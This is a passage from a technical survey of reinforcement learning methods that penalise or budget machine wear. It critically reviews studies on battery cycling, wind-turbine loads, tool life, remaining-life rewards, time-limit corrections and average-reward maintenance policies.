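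The learned policy had the best reward for all nine pairs and the least damage for eight of them, often by a wide margin. For the ninth, with batteries of sizes 3 and 5, it did the most damage, 0.35 against 0.31 for the naive policy. Srinivasa and colleagues describe the learned policy as less damaging in every case, which is not true for this pair.

The greedy policy is stronger evidence that a policy can earn more reward while doing more damage. It earned more reward than the naive policy for all nine pairs of sizes, but did more total damage for seven of them. Someone choosing between the two policies by reward alone would have picked the more harmful one in those seven cases.

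The most likely explanation for this is that the researchers measured the damage with a different formula from the one in the reward. In the damage formula, one full cycle counts for 2.2 times as much as two half-depth cycles. In the reward, it would count for about 1.5 times as much if $\beta$ is 1.3 (the researchers don't give their value). An agent can then improve its reward by replacing many shallow cycles with a few deep ones, even though this increases the measured damage. Discounting can't be the cause, because the rewards in the table are undiscounted totals. The experiment doesn't test the formula explanation, but using one formula for both would be an easy check. Each figure also comes from a single run, so chance may play a part in the 3-and-5 case.

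The second test used a real signal that the American grid operator PJM sent out in 2013, with a request every ten seconds for almost 13 days. The proxy reward worked much better in this test. For all eleven pairs of battery sizes, the learned policy did between 21% and 55% less damage than the naive one, and the greedy policy also did less damage than the naive one.

Most of that gain came from the penalty for damage rather than from learning to plan. For four of the eleven pairs, the learned and greedy policies had identical results. With two batteries of size 10, the learned policy did 2.6% more damage than the greedy one, despite a slightly better reward. Looking ahead helped mainly with large batteries. With two batteries of size 100, the greedy policy cut the naive policy's damage by 42% and the learned policy cut it by 55%. The researchers trained and tested on the same recording, so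 the learned policy's advantage might be smaller on a new signal.

### Two alternative charges for cycles

Kwon and Zhu use the same per-step penalty but give the agent more history. The fleet agent gets only the current switching point, which isn't enough to predict where the reference will jump when a small cycle closes. Kwon and Zhu include the last three switching points in the state, along with the battery's charge, the electricity price and the grid's request. They also set the discount factor to 1 and prove that the penalties then add up to the full rainflow cost, assuming a cycle of zero depth costs nothing.

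Three points are enough to track one cycle inside another, but not deeper nesting. The update rule discards the oldest point when a new one arrives, so if one long discharge closes two nested cycles in a row, the reference point for the rest of the discharge may already have been discarded. The fleet researchers' running list avoids this problem. But an agent would be harder to train if it had to observe a list of varying length, which is presumably why neither group tried that.

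The simpler alternative, which Kwon and Zhu take from earlier work by Cao and colleagues, is to linearise the cost. After each episode, the trainer adds up the rainflow cost of all the cycles, divides it by the total charge that moved in or out, and uses the result as a flat cost per unit of charge in the next episode. The agent doesn't need to remember switching points, and any standard algorithm can use the reward.

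But the flat penalty ignores depth, which matters most, so it never gives the agent a reason to prefer shallow cycles to deep ones. Suppose the last episode consisted of half-depth swings, under the same charges as before with $\beta = 1.3$. The penalty is then $1.83\alpha$ per full battery's worth of charge. If the agent now makes a full-depth swing, it is penalized $1.83\alpha$ for $2.67\alpha$ of damage. The trainer corrects the penalty to $2.67\alpha$ for the next episode, which makes it 46% too high for half-depth swings.

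Kwon and Zhu trained one agent with each charge on real electricity prices and grid signals, then tested both on 60 days of data. The agent with the cycle-based charge had the higher total reward on 44 days, or 49 when they doubled the cost of wear. That agent was likely to win because both were graded on the cycle-based cost, which only it had trained on. It is more informative that almost all of the gain came from lower wear, with little change in trading income or in how well the battery followed the grid's requests. The agent trained with the flat price had run extra cycles of moderate depth that earned very little.

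### A limit in place of a price

When nobody knows what damage costs, a trainer can set a limit on it. *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates three wind turbines, each with its own agent. Turning a turbine slightly away from the wind steers its wake past the turbines behind it, which increases the farm's power output but can also increase the fatigue load on the blades. The agents share a reward for extra power. They are penalized only when the highest blade load on the farm exceeds the highest load under ordinary control by more than 10%, 20% or 30%, and the penalty grows with the excess.

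Below the limit, extra load is free, so the agents have no reason to avoid it. Such limits can also be looser than they sound. With the exponent of 5 from the earlier metal example, 10% more load would use up life 1.6 times as fast and 30% more would use it up 3.7 times as fast. (The exponent for a turbine blade may be quite different.)

The agents with limits of 20% and 30% kept the loads down in turbulence they had not seen in training, but produced somewhat less power as a result. The agents with the 10% limit did not reliably stay within it, and they produced more power than those with the 20% limit. The penalty had also stayed active for much longer during their training. Åstrand and colleagues suspect that these agents operate so close to the limit that unfamiliar turbulence pushes them over it. The researchers tested one set of agents per limit in one turbulence pattern. They report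 loads but not how long the turbines last, so the effect on the turbines' lives remains unknown.

### Effects on battery life

To find out whether a damage penalty makes anything last longer, researchers have to run the policy until something wears out. Yuan, Li and Zou (2026) did this in *Filter-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging*, using a detailed simulation of a commercial lithium-ion cell. Their agent repeatedly charges the cell from 20% to 80% as quickly as it can, until the cell has lost a fifth of its capacity. The reward penalises distance from the target, abrupt changes in current, and voltage above a limit that depends on the cell's health. It also has a health term that penalises high current and any recent decline in capacity.

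The health estimates contain a random error of 2%, as they might in a real car. The full method smooths them before use. Lifetimes are measured in equivalent full cycles, the total charge delivered divided by the capacity of a new cell.

| Charging method | Average charging time (minutes) | Equivalent full cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard charging | 26.2 | 902 |
| Fixed three-stage rule | 26.9 | 1,074 |
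| Learned, no health term, raw health estimates | 24.9 | 679 |
| Learned, no health term, smoothed estimates | 24.8 | 1,017 |
| Learned, full reward, smoothed estimates | 26.0 | 1,096 |

The best learned policy made the cell last 21% longer than standard charging and charged it slightly faster. But a fixed rule with no learning, which lowers the current at 40% and again at 60% charge, extended the cell's life by 19%. Yuan and colleagues also trained a variant with a different smoothing filter. Over five training runs, the average life was 1,018 cycles, shorter than with the fixed rule. So it's hard to argue from these results that an engineer needs a learned policy to get most of the benefit.

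They also retrained the agent with one part of the reward removed at a time, three times per version. Removing the health term shortened the cell's life by 12% and the charging time by 17%, a trade-off that the term is meant to control. Removing the penalty on abrupt changes in current, which was included to keep the control smooth, lengthened the cell's life by almost 10% but made charging take 5% longer. A reward term that isn't designed to limit damage can therefore affect a machine's life nearly as much as the damage term does.

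The learned policy charges a young cell aggressively and an old one more gently. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a long-horizon objective, but that seems doubtful. They trained the agent one charge at a time, with a discount factor of 0.995 and a decision every 20 seconds. The effective horizon is therefore 200 steps, or a little over an hour, which covers less than three charges, while the cell lasts for about a thousand full cycles. The gentler charging of old cells more likely comes from how the step-by-step penalties change with the cell's estimated health than from planning over its life.

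The agent that used the raw health estimates had the worst result in the table, a loss of 25%. The reference rate of ageing in the reward is a 20% loss over 600 cycles, or about 0.03% per cycle, so a 2% error in the health estimate is about 60 times as large as the damage from a typical charge. Smoothing helps, but a smoothed decline over the last 20 charges mostly reflects earlier actions, which the agent can no longer change. A penalty on current is only a rough stand-in for damage, but it changes immediately with the agent's actions.

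## Rewarding predicted remaining life

A single action barely changes a machine's measured health, but it can change a forecast of how long the machine will last. If an agent runs the machine more gently, the predicted remaining useful life rises immediately. Some researchers have therefore included this prediction in the reward, so the agent gets a higher reward when the machine is expected to last longer.

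### A motor with a target lifetime

Jha, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, which they first presented in 2019, simulated an electric motor whose shaft wears as it turns. At full voltage the shaft failed after about 3.4 seconds, and they wanted it to last for 9. (They chose the scales to make the simulation easy.) The desired remaining life starts at 9 seconds and counts down with the clock, and the agent loses reward whenever the predicted life differs from it:

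$$r = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.1\,i^2 + 0.1\,\omega^2 + 10\,u^2 + 100\,(L^* - L)^2\right)$$

Here $i$ is the current, $\omega$ the shaft's speed, $u$ the voltage, $L^*$ the desired remaining life and $L$ the predicted one. The software calculates $L$ by running models of the motor and the wear forward until the shaft fails, assuming the voltage stays constant.

Jha and colleagues turned to learning because they had no formula for how an action changes a machine's remaining life from one step to the next. Classical control design normally needs such a formula, called a transition model, for each quantity involved. Transition models often exist for the wear of a component but rarely for remaining life, which depends on everything the machine will do later. A simulation can still calculate the remaining life at any given moment, which is enough for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value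 of each action from recorded steps without a transition model.

After about 1,500 practice runs, the agent learned to make the shaft last about 9 seconds. Its discount factor was 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 steps, or 0.2 seconds. An agent with such a short horizon would normally ignore a failure 9 seconds away. The prediction makes the current step's reward reflect that failure, which is the main advantage of this method.

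The shaft lasted longer only because it turned more slowly. In this wear model, damage depends only on how far the shaft has turned, so the shaft always fails after the same total rotation. To last 9 seconds instead of 3.4, it has to turn 62% more slowly on average. Current, speed and voltage all lower the reward, so the agent's only reason to run the motor is the penalty for exceeding the target life. If the reward simply increased with predicted life, the agent would have left the motor off.

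### Paying for tool life only when the task succeeds

Wu and colleagues, who trained the robot arm to push an object with a tool, prevent this by paying for tool life only in episodes where the arm completes the task. After each episode, they simulate the stresses in the tool and use Miner's rule to predict its life, $\eta$. The life reward is

$$R_{\text{life}} = \frac{\eta - \eta_{\text{lower}}}{\eta_{\text{upper}} - \eta_{\text{lower}}}$$

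if the arm completed the task, and zero if it did not. The two bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the lives predicted in recent episodes. A typical bad result therefore earns about 0 and a typical good one about 1. To stop the bounds from jumping, the trainer moves them only a fifth of the way towards their new values after each episode.

The life figure arrives only after the last action, a delay that would slow learning, as it does with battery cycles. Wu and colleagues therefore add a share of the life reward to every step:

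$$R_t = R_{\text{task},t} + 0.95^{\,T-t}\,R_{\text{life}}$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode, 20 steps for pushing. The last action gets the full life reward and the first gets a little over a third of it. This assumes that later actions matter more, which may be wrong. If one hard shove at the start does most of the damage, that shove gets the smallest share of the blame. The agent can still learn to avoid it, since episodes that begin with a hard shove earn less at every step, but it will probably need more of them.

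The researchers use percentiles because nobody knows beforehand how long a tool could last. They compared this with a fixed formula, $1 - 1/\eta$, which also rises with life. Under Miner's rule, $1/\eta$ is approximately the damage done by one episode, so the fixed formula amounts to a penalty of 1 for using up the whole tool. That penalty is far too small to have much effect, since doubling a tool's life from 844 pushes to 1,682 would raise the reward by only 0.0006. The fixed formula led to shorter lives than the percentile method on all four tools, with little improvement during training. The comparison shows that the life reward needs a sensible scale, but not that the scale has to keep moving, because the researchers didn't test a fixed formula with a larger penalty.

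A moving scale has a disadvantage too, because it changes what tool life is worth relative to the task. Suppose recent lives range from 200 to 1,000 episodes early in training and from 4,000 to 4,400 later. An extra 400 episodes then earns 0.5 at first and 1 later, although the later gain is a much smaller share of the tool's life. This makes it hard for an owner who knows a tool's price to build it into the reward. A success with a predicted life below the scale's lower bound also gets a negative life reward, while a failure gets zero, so only the task reward favours the success.

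### Results in simulation and on real tools

Wu and colleagues designed four tools with weak sections in different places and ran 100 simulated pushing trials with each. The life reward raised the average predicted life to between 1.33 and 8.01 times that achieved by an agent rewarded only for the task. The object ended up about as close to its goal with either agent.

They also trained the arm to press down a door handle and pull the door open by 30 degrees, using two of the tools. The life reward raised the tools' predicted life by factors of 4.61 and 6.49, and the agents trained with and without it opened the door every time. With the first tool, the agent trained only on the task hooked the handle with a weak part of the tool, while the agent with the life reward pressed straight down with a stronger part.

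The researchers then printed the two tools in plastic, cut small notches in them to speed up failure, and had a real robot use them until they broke. They did this three times for each combination of tool, task and policy. In two of the combinations, the tool was still intact when they stopped the test.

| Task and tool | Uses before failure: task reward only | Uses before failure: with life reward | Gain |
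|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 | 2.0 times |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | over 900 | over 3 times |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | over 1,900 | over 3 times |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 | 1.6 times |

This is much stronger evidence than a simulated lifespan, because the tools really broke and their lifespans didn't depend on a model's prediction. In the pushing task, the tools also broke close to where the stress simulation had predicted.

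The size of the gain was less predictable. For opening the door with tool 2, the gain was 6.49 times in simulation but only 1.6 times on the real robot. The notches may explain some of the difference, since they changed the tool's weak points. The agent may also have found behaviour that the simulation rated too highly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so the simulated gains are best used to rank policies, not to forecast tool life.

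### Why low torque doesn't mean low stress

Making the robot push gently would be simpler than running a stress simulation. Wu and colleagues tested this approach by training another agent to minimise the torque at the end of the arm, where it holds the tool. They scaled its reward with the same percentile method. This agent somewhat extended the predicted life of tools 1, 3 and 4, but it did badly on tool 2, and on tool 4 it did far worse than the life-rewarded agent.

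Torque at the arm measures the load on the whole tool, but a tool breaks where the stress is highest, and stress also depends on the tool's shape. When a flat bar bends, halving its thickness makes the stress four times as high for the same bending load. Suppose an agent finds a contact point that cuts the load by 30% but sends it through a section half as thick. The stress there is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 times what it was in the thicker section. With the exponent of 5 from the earlier metal example, the tool's life falls by a factor of about 170.

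The torque agent made this kind of mistake. When it pushed forwards with tool 2 and sideways with tool 4, the contact points with the lowest torque also produced the highest internal stress. But a robot can measure torque while it works, and not the stress inside an ordinary tool. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent therefore can't keep learning from tool life after it leaves the simulator.

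### Batteries, a rocket engine and a hydraulic pump

Other researchers use estimates of health or remaining life without trying to slow wear. *Predictive maintenance optimization for industrial equipment* (2025) uses a life predictor to decide when to repair a machine, and *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) estimates the strength of worn joints so that a robot can compensate for them. Three other projects do change how a system runs to make it last, one with learning and two with classical control.

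In *A prescriptive Dirichlet power allocation policy with deep reinforcement learning*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to share a power demand among several batteries. The system stops when any battery runs flat, so a weak battery can end the run while the others still hold charge. The agent observes the total demand and each battery's current and voltage, then chooses the share each battery supplies. The shares add up to 1, so the agent can't make the batteries last by supplying less power.

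The agent earns 1 for every step in which all the batteries are still running, so its reward depends on actual running time, not a prediction. This is possible because one discharge is short enough to simulate to the end. With this kind of reward, an agent can't exploit a bad life predictor, though the battery simulator could still be wrong.

Tian and colleagues compared the agent with an equal split over 5,000 random starting conditions and demands. The agent ran four batteries 15.2% longer on average and eight batteries 31.9% longer. It ran four used batteries that had aged by different amounts 151.0% longer, but an equal split is a weak baseline in that case because it drains the worst battery long before the others. The researchers also tried four simple rules that gave fixed, larger shares to the batteries with higher voltages, but with these the batteries ran only 8% to 76% as long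 as with the equal split.

These gains are in how long the batteries run before they need recharging, not in how many years they last. Tian and colleagues expect that better sharing could also extend the batteries' lifetime, but they did not test this over repeated charges.

The rocket engine and the pump use classical control. Thuillier, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostics Aware Control Design for Extended Remaining Useful Life*, simulated a small reusable rocket engine whose combustion chamber develops cracks. They assumed an exponential wear model, in which damage $d$ grows by a fixed proportion at each step for a given control input $u$. This gave them the formula for remaining life that the earlier motor project had lacked:

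$$L = \frac{\log(D_{\text{fail}}/d)}{\log(1 + \alpha u T_s)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps left, $D_{\text{fail}}$ is the damage at failure, $\alpha$ is the estimated wear rate and $T_s$ is the length of a step. This formula made learning unnecessary. Whenever the predicted life falls short of the target, the controller lowers the chamber pressure by an amount that balances the shortfall against the loss of performance. The simulated engine lasted 7,327 seconds instead of 6,988, a gain of 4.9%.

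Käki, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *A Health Aware Control Design for Extending the Remaining Useful Life*, simulated a hydraulic actuator for steering heavy vehicles. Its pump wears as it turns and leaks more and more. They used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model of the system and carries out the first step of the plan. The penalty on pump use rises when the pump's predicted life is too short for its mission. The pump lasted for 1,327 seconds instead of 1,292 under an ordinary controller, a gain of 2.75%. (The researchers sped up the wear so that the simulation would finish in a reasonable time.)

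### What a policy gains from a wrong prediction

The motor, engine and pump predictions all assume that the machine will keep running as it does now, so an agent can raise its predicted life by briefly slowing down. In the rocket simulation, the predicted life had almost run out near 7,000 seconds, then rose again when the controller cut the pressure, though no crack had closed. Käki and colleagues note that their pump's predicted life tends to infinity as its speed approaches zero. They suggest adding a small constant to the formula, and they smooth the speed over 20 seconds before predicting. Smoothing reduces the reward for a brief slowdown, but a longer one could still inflate the prediction.

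When the load varies between episodes, rewarding predicted life can favor a policy that breaks the tool sooner, even if the damage model is exactly right. Suppose a policy alternates between gentle episodes that use up 0.0001 of a tool's life and rough ones that use up 0.002. Their predicted lives are 10,000 and 500 episodes, which average 5,250. But the average damage is 0.00105 per episode, so the tool breaks after about 950. A steadier policy that always uses up 0.0005 has a predicted and actual life of 2,000 episodes. If the reward is proportional to predicted life, the alternating policy gets a higher average reward, even though it breaks the tool in less than half the time.

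In the tool experiment, the object's starting position varied and the researchers averaged predicted lives over the trials, which may have affected the results. The same problem could be another reason why the door-opening gain shrank on the real robot. Averaging the damage first and then converting it into a life avoids this. A per-step damage penalty also avoids it, because damage, unlike predicted life, adds up across episodes.

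Predictors trained on data also make errors, and an agent that searches hard for high scores will tend to find those errors. Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured this with simulated robots in *Goodhart in the Planner*. Their scorer learned from comparisons between pairs of robot movements and did not predict remaining life, but the problem is the same in principle. At each step, the planner generates 256 candidate plans close to what an imitation-trained policy would do, scores them, and acts on their weighted average. Harder search gives more weight to the plans with the highest scores.

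Harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, although the scorers were still right on 75% to 97% of unseen comparisons. In one task, a robot had to open a drawer, and the scorer was trained on 300 human comparisons. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search and in none with the harder searches. When the planner used the true reward on the same task, search raised the return from the imitation policy's 898 to 1,090, so the fault was in the scorer.

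Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on how much a planner can trust its scores. An error that applies equally to every plan does no harm, because it doesn't change which plan wins. What matters is $\sigma$, the spread of the errors across the candidate plans:

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \text{predicted gain} - \sigma s$$

Both gains are relative to the average candidate, and $s$ measures how far the planner's weights are from equal. For a planner that picks the best of 256 plans, $s$ is about 16. If a life predictor's errors had a spread $\sigma$ of 50 episodes, this planner could, in the worst case, gain 800 episodes of predicted life and no real life. Typical errors would do less harm. But a predictor's accuracy on old records is weak evidence about $\sigma$, because the plans the planner weights most heavily may be very different from those records.

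*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models of the world as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This definition helps to separate harmful errors from harmless ones. The stress simulation may have exaggerated the gain from the life reward, but it met this standard for each pair of policies that Wu and colleagues tested on the robot, because the policy it ranked higher did last longer. The predictor would fail to meet it for the alternating and steady policies above if it simply averaged their lives.

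The best check is to test the behaviour the agent has learned. Of the remedies Bakshi and Bose tried, labelling the planner's own movements helped most. For tools, this means using some until they break under the new policy and correcting the predictor with the results. Training entirely on the real machine would avoid a simulator's errors, but it can also wear the machine out. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a walking robot that couldn't reproduce behaviour that had earned high rewards in simulation, but that gradually wore holes in its feet while learning on hardware. For an expensive machine, a few tests to destruction after training in simulation would probably do less damage.

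### Longer life or less work

A machine that lasts longer may simply be doing less each day. The projects differ a great deal on this point.

| Project | Method | Gain | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Learning | 1.6 to over 3 times the uses (real tools) | Stronger parts of the tool take the load |
| Tian and colleagues | Learning | 15% to 151% longer per charge | Batteries share the same demand better |
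| Jha and colleagues | Learning | 3.4 to 9 seconds | The motor turns more slowly |
| Thuillier and colleagues | Classical control | 4.9% longer | The chamber pressure is lower |
| Käki and colleagues | Classical control | 2.75% longer | The pump turns less |

The tool and the batteries offer several ways to do the same job, and some cause less damage. The motor, the engine and the pump each have one main control, and turning it down reduces both wear and output. So these results don't show that learning extends life while classical control only reduces effort, because the motor agent was also learned and could only slow down.

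In the pump's wear model, leakage grows by a fixed percentage with each turn, so apart from random variation the pump fails after a fixed number of turns. A 2.75% longer life therefore means the pump turned about 2.7% more slowly on average. The actuator completed slightly more steering cycles before failing, but it followed the required movements less closely. Käki and colleagues add that a driver who notices sluggish steering may steer harder, which could cancel the gain.

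Slowing down makes economic sense only if wear falls faster than output. This can happen in metal fatigue, because damage rises steeply with stress. If earnings and wear are both proportional to speed, then earnings minus the cost of wear are too, and the best speed is either the maximum or zero, whatever the damage price. A target lifetime can still justify a slower speed when a machine has to survive until a certain date, such as the end of a mission. Without such a date, the target just spreads the same work over a longer time.

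Researchers need to report total output as well as lifetime to tell these cases apart. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) reports both for simulated floor layers, whose knees wear out as they work. Each worker receives a pain-like signal during harmful work and switches to other tasks when the signal reaches a limit.

The longest career does not always have the highest output. Floor layers who worked at full effort lasted until age 55.2, with a career output of 33.7. Those who spared the knee from the first day lasted until 61.5, but their output rose only to 34.4. Workers who felt the damage, remembered which tasks had caused it and switched to others lasted until 59.6 and produced 36.1. An agent rewarded only for the length of its working life would spare the knee from the start, and would work about two years longer than the workers who switched tasks but produce less.

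A prediction made from one episode can also miss ways to extend a tool's life without reducing the work it does. Suppose a tool has two equally strong edges. Alternating between them could make the tool last about twice as long, because each edge would take half the load cycles. But every episode would have the same predicted life as before, so the reward would not favour alternating. Wu and colleagues recognise that their agent follows one fixed policy however worn the tool is, and they suggest adding a second decision-maker that switches between policies as wear builds up. This decision-maker would need data on how much damage earlier episodes had done to each part of the tool.

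## Carrying the damage from one episode to the next

A damage price keeps the episodes separate and corrects the score inside each one. A trainer can instead connect the episodes, so that the condition in which one run leaves the machine affects the next. This gives up something useful. Meinert and colleagues point out that resets make learning easier and more stable, because the trainer can sample runs again and again from controlled starting conditions. (Developers who train language-model agents in sessions without resets give up the same thing.)

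### Keeping the damage and showing it to the agent

The simplest change is to stop repairing the machine between episodes. If episode $k$ starts with damage $D_k$ and does damage $d_k$, the next one starts at

$$D_{k+1} = D_k + d_k$$

instead of at zero. The agent's observation should then include $D$, because an action that is safe on a new machine may break an old one. An agent that can't tell the two apart has to settle for one compromise.

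Jeong and colleagues, who simulated the solar-powered bridge sensors, gave their agent each battery's accumulated wear, charge and latest change in charge, along with each sensor's current mode. The reward was the share of active sensors minus a small penalty for uneven wear. The table compares this agent with one that had neither the wear reading nor the penalty, over the simulated test year.

| Sensors | Agent | Time active | Average battery life used | Standard deviation (points) |
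|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | With wear terms | 91.2% | 2.89% | 0.04 |
| 16 | Without | 59.7% | 1.66% | 0.83 |
| 56 | With wear terms | 91.1% | 2.89% | 0.07 |
| 56 | Without | 39.7% | 0.89% | 0.54 |
| 112 | With wear terms | 90.1% | 2.87% | 0.12 |
| 112 | Without | 35.4% | 0.78% | 0.49 |

The wear terms evened out the damage across batteries but did not reduce it. In the 16-sensor network, a battery with wear one standard deviation above the comparison agent's average had used up 2.5% of its life, less than the typical battery under the wear-aware agent. The wear-aware agent's batteries would therefore fail together, as the researchers intended, but not later than the comparison agent's.

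The comparison is weaker than it looks. The agent without wear terms had only one goal, to keep sensors active, but it did much worse at that than the agent with two goals. It had failed to learn its task, and a better-trained version might have kept as many sensors active as the other agent did. The researchers also changed the observation and the reward together, so the results can't show which change helped.

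Software can calculate battery wear from the charging history, but cracks and worn bearings are often hidden. The observation is then incomplete even if the damage persists. The usual remedy is to give the agent a *belief*, a probability for each possible damage state, which it updates after every action and observation:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts how the damage $s$ changes under action $a$, and the factor in front corrects the prediction with the new observation $o$. *Synergistic operation and maintenance enabling lifecycle-aware opportunistic management of offshore wind energy* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses such a belief for a simulated wind turbine. They assume that an inspection finds half of all blade cracks 2.7 millimetres long and 90% of those 7.9 millimetres long. If the two lengths are equally likely beforehand and an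 inspection finds nothing, the chance of the longer crack falls from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%.

A belief depends on a model of how wear develops, and that model can rule out some mistakes. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization*, combine readings from several noisy sensors in a model where a machine's condition can only stay the same or get worse until someone maintains it. A bearing that cools during a pause therefore can't count as repaired. However, according to *Risk or Replace* (2026), exact planning with beliefs becomes intractable for many wear models, such as those with many damage states or several unknown parameters.

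### Giving the final condition a value

Persistent damage still doesn't affect most episodes' scores, because the bill arrives only when the machine breaks. A *boundary value* $V(D)$ brings it forward by adding the worth of the machine's final condition to the episode's return:

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T + V(D_T)$$

For the machine that costs 1,000 to replace, let $V(D) = -1{,}000D$. Each episode then lowers the machine's value by exactly what the damage price would have deducted, so a straight-line boundary value is equivalent to a damage price charged at the end of each episode. If the boundary value is curved, its slope sets the price, which can then differ between a new machine and an old one. The boundary value can also depend on how much longer the owner needs the machine.

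Without a boundary value, an agent isn't penalised for damage that its last step causes after the episode ends. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a task in which the agent can stay put for no reward or jump into a trap. Jumping gives a reward of 1, but every later step in the trap gives −1. An agent that knows how much time is left learns to wait until the last step and then jump. They found the same behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot, which learned to throw itself forward and fall as time ran out to gain a little distance.

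This is the best policy if the world really ends with the episode. If it doesn't, the remedy is to treat the time limit as an interruption. Many algorithms already learn an estimate $v$ of the future reward from each state, and they can add that estimate where the episode stops:

$$v(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, v(s_T)\right]$$

Here $G_{t:T}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ up to the time limit. In the trap, with a discount factor of 0.99, the value of all later steps is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so jumping at the last moment is worth 1 − 99 = −98 and the agent stays put. With this correction, the one-legged robot trained on 200-step episodes and then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from the correction, especially for simulated robots that often reach the time limit.

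The correction suits slow damage because nobody has to set $V(D)$ by hand. As the agent learns the policy, it also estimates the future reward still possible with the part in its current condition, even if the part is irreplaceable. But the correction still discounts rewards that come after the episode ends, so the learned value of a gearbox's condition will hardly reflect a failure 500 episodes later.

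### Starting episodes at random ages

An agent can't learn what a worn machine is worth if it has never run one. In the example, a gently run machine fails once in 2,000 episodes. A trainer who always starts with a new machine has to simulate its whole life to see one failure, and the agent needs many failures to learn from.

Short episodes can together cover a machine's whole life if each starts with the machine at a random age. Episodes that start close to failure teach the agent how bad failure is. Those that start slightly earlier end in states whose value the agent already knows roughly, and so on back to a new machine. This works only if the agent counts the value of the machine's condition at the end of each episode, because otherwise every episode that ends before a failure looks harmless.

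Bellani, Compare and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Developing a Novel Framework for Practical PHM*, trained an agent this way to run a simulated pump with a growing crack. They used 8,000 episodes of 100 decisions, made 12 hours apart, so each episode covered 50 days, while a new pump at the lowest load lasts about 250 days. They drew the pump's state at the start of each episode uniformly from all possible states. Their learning rule adds the estimated value of the next state at every decision, including the last.

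Bellani and colleagues chose random starts because real equipment spends most of its time lightly worn, which leaves the agent with little data about the states where its choices matter most. In their crack model, a pump at constant load spends about 73% of its life with a crack less than half the length at which it fails. Drawing crack lengths uniformly reduces that share to half. But the trained agent still made odd choices when cracks were longest, such as running the pump at full load just before failure, and they suspect that it had visited those states too rarely.

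When damage grows at a steady rate, starting episodes at uniformly random damage levels produces failures no more often than one long run would. A gently run machine still fails in one episode out of 2,000. Random starts save the trainer from simulating the years between starting points, but to see more failures, the trainer has to start more episodes near the end of the machine's life.

All this requires a simulator that can create a plausible worn machine, which is harder than setting one number. Patankar and Ray found that a crack's growth depends not only on its length but also on its opening stress, which reflects recent loads. A simulator that draws a random crack length and ignores this stress may train the agent on machines that could not exist. Training on real machines instead is hardly practical, because it would mean running many of them at a loss, as Bellani and colleagues point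 out.

### Averaging over an unending run

Another way to remove the boundary is to imagine that the run never ends and to maximise the average reward per unit of time:

$$g = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T\right]$$

There is no discount factor, so a replacement bill counts in full however late it arrives. The owner wants to compare this average, which for the example machine is 8 per episode with fast running and 8.5 with gentle running.

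The agent still has to learn which actions raise the average. It does this with *relative values*, which measure how much better or worse than average things will go from a given state. Under gentle running, each episode earns 9, which is 0.5 more than the average, and adds 0.0005 to the damage. To balance this, the relative value $h(D)$ must fall by 0.5 per episode, so its slope is

$$\frac{-0.5}{0.0005} = -1{,}000.$$

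The agent learned the cost of a unit of damage solely from occasional bills for a new machine.

*Offline Learning of Maintenance Policies Using Reinforcement Learning and Historical Maintenance Data* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) uses this objective to train an agent to decide when to replace a worn unit. In the simulation, the unit fails when its wear reaches 15. A planned replacement costs 50, a replacement after failure costs 100, and downtime costs extra. The agent could not experiment and learned instead from 100 records of past inspections, each giving the wear, the decision, the wear at the next inspection and the cost.

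| Policy | Replaces at wear of | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10.8 | 5.08 |
| Learned from random decisions | 10.1 | 5.18 |
| Learned from four mixed policies | 10.3 | 5.16 |
| A very cautious owner | 5 | 7.92 |
| Learned from the cautious owner's records, with added data | 8 | 5.79 |

With varied records, the learned policies cost within 2% of the optimum. The cautious owner's records were not enough. This owner replaced every unit found with wear above 5, so the records didn't show what happens to a unit left running beyond that point. Tran and colleagues added 25 made-up records that applied the growth seen on lightly worn units to more worn ones. This is valid in their simulation, where wear grows at the same average rate at any age. For a crack that speeds up as it grows, the same method would make old parts look safer than they are. Many real maintenance records probably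 resemble the cautious owner's.

The average-reward objective requires a process that continues indefinitely. If nobody can replace a satellite's battery, the satellite receives no reward after the battery fails, and every policy has the same long-run average of zero. Learning can also be unstable. Tran and colleagues note that the simplest update makes the value estimates drift without limit. They prevent this by subtracting the value of a fixed reference state at each update.

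Some researchers keep the discount factor and set it close to 1 as an approximation. Bellani and colleagues do this with a factor of 0.99. But with 12-hour steps the effective horizon is only 50 days, a fifth of a new pump's life at the lowest load. (Even with the right horizon, a learner given a whole lifetime may overwork the machine early on.)

### Learning a price from a damage budget

An owner who can't say what damage costs may know how long a machine has to last. This gives a budget: a machine that must survive 1,000 episodes can lose 0.001 of its life in each. The trainer then asks for the highest return $J_r$ that keeps the average damage $J_d$ within the budget $B$. The standard method trains the agent on

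$$J_r - \lambda\,(J_d - B)$$

and adjusts the *multiplier* $\lambda$ after each round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_d - B)\right)$$

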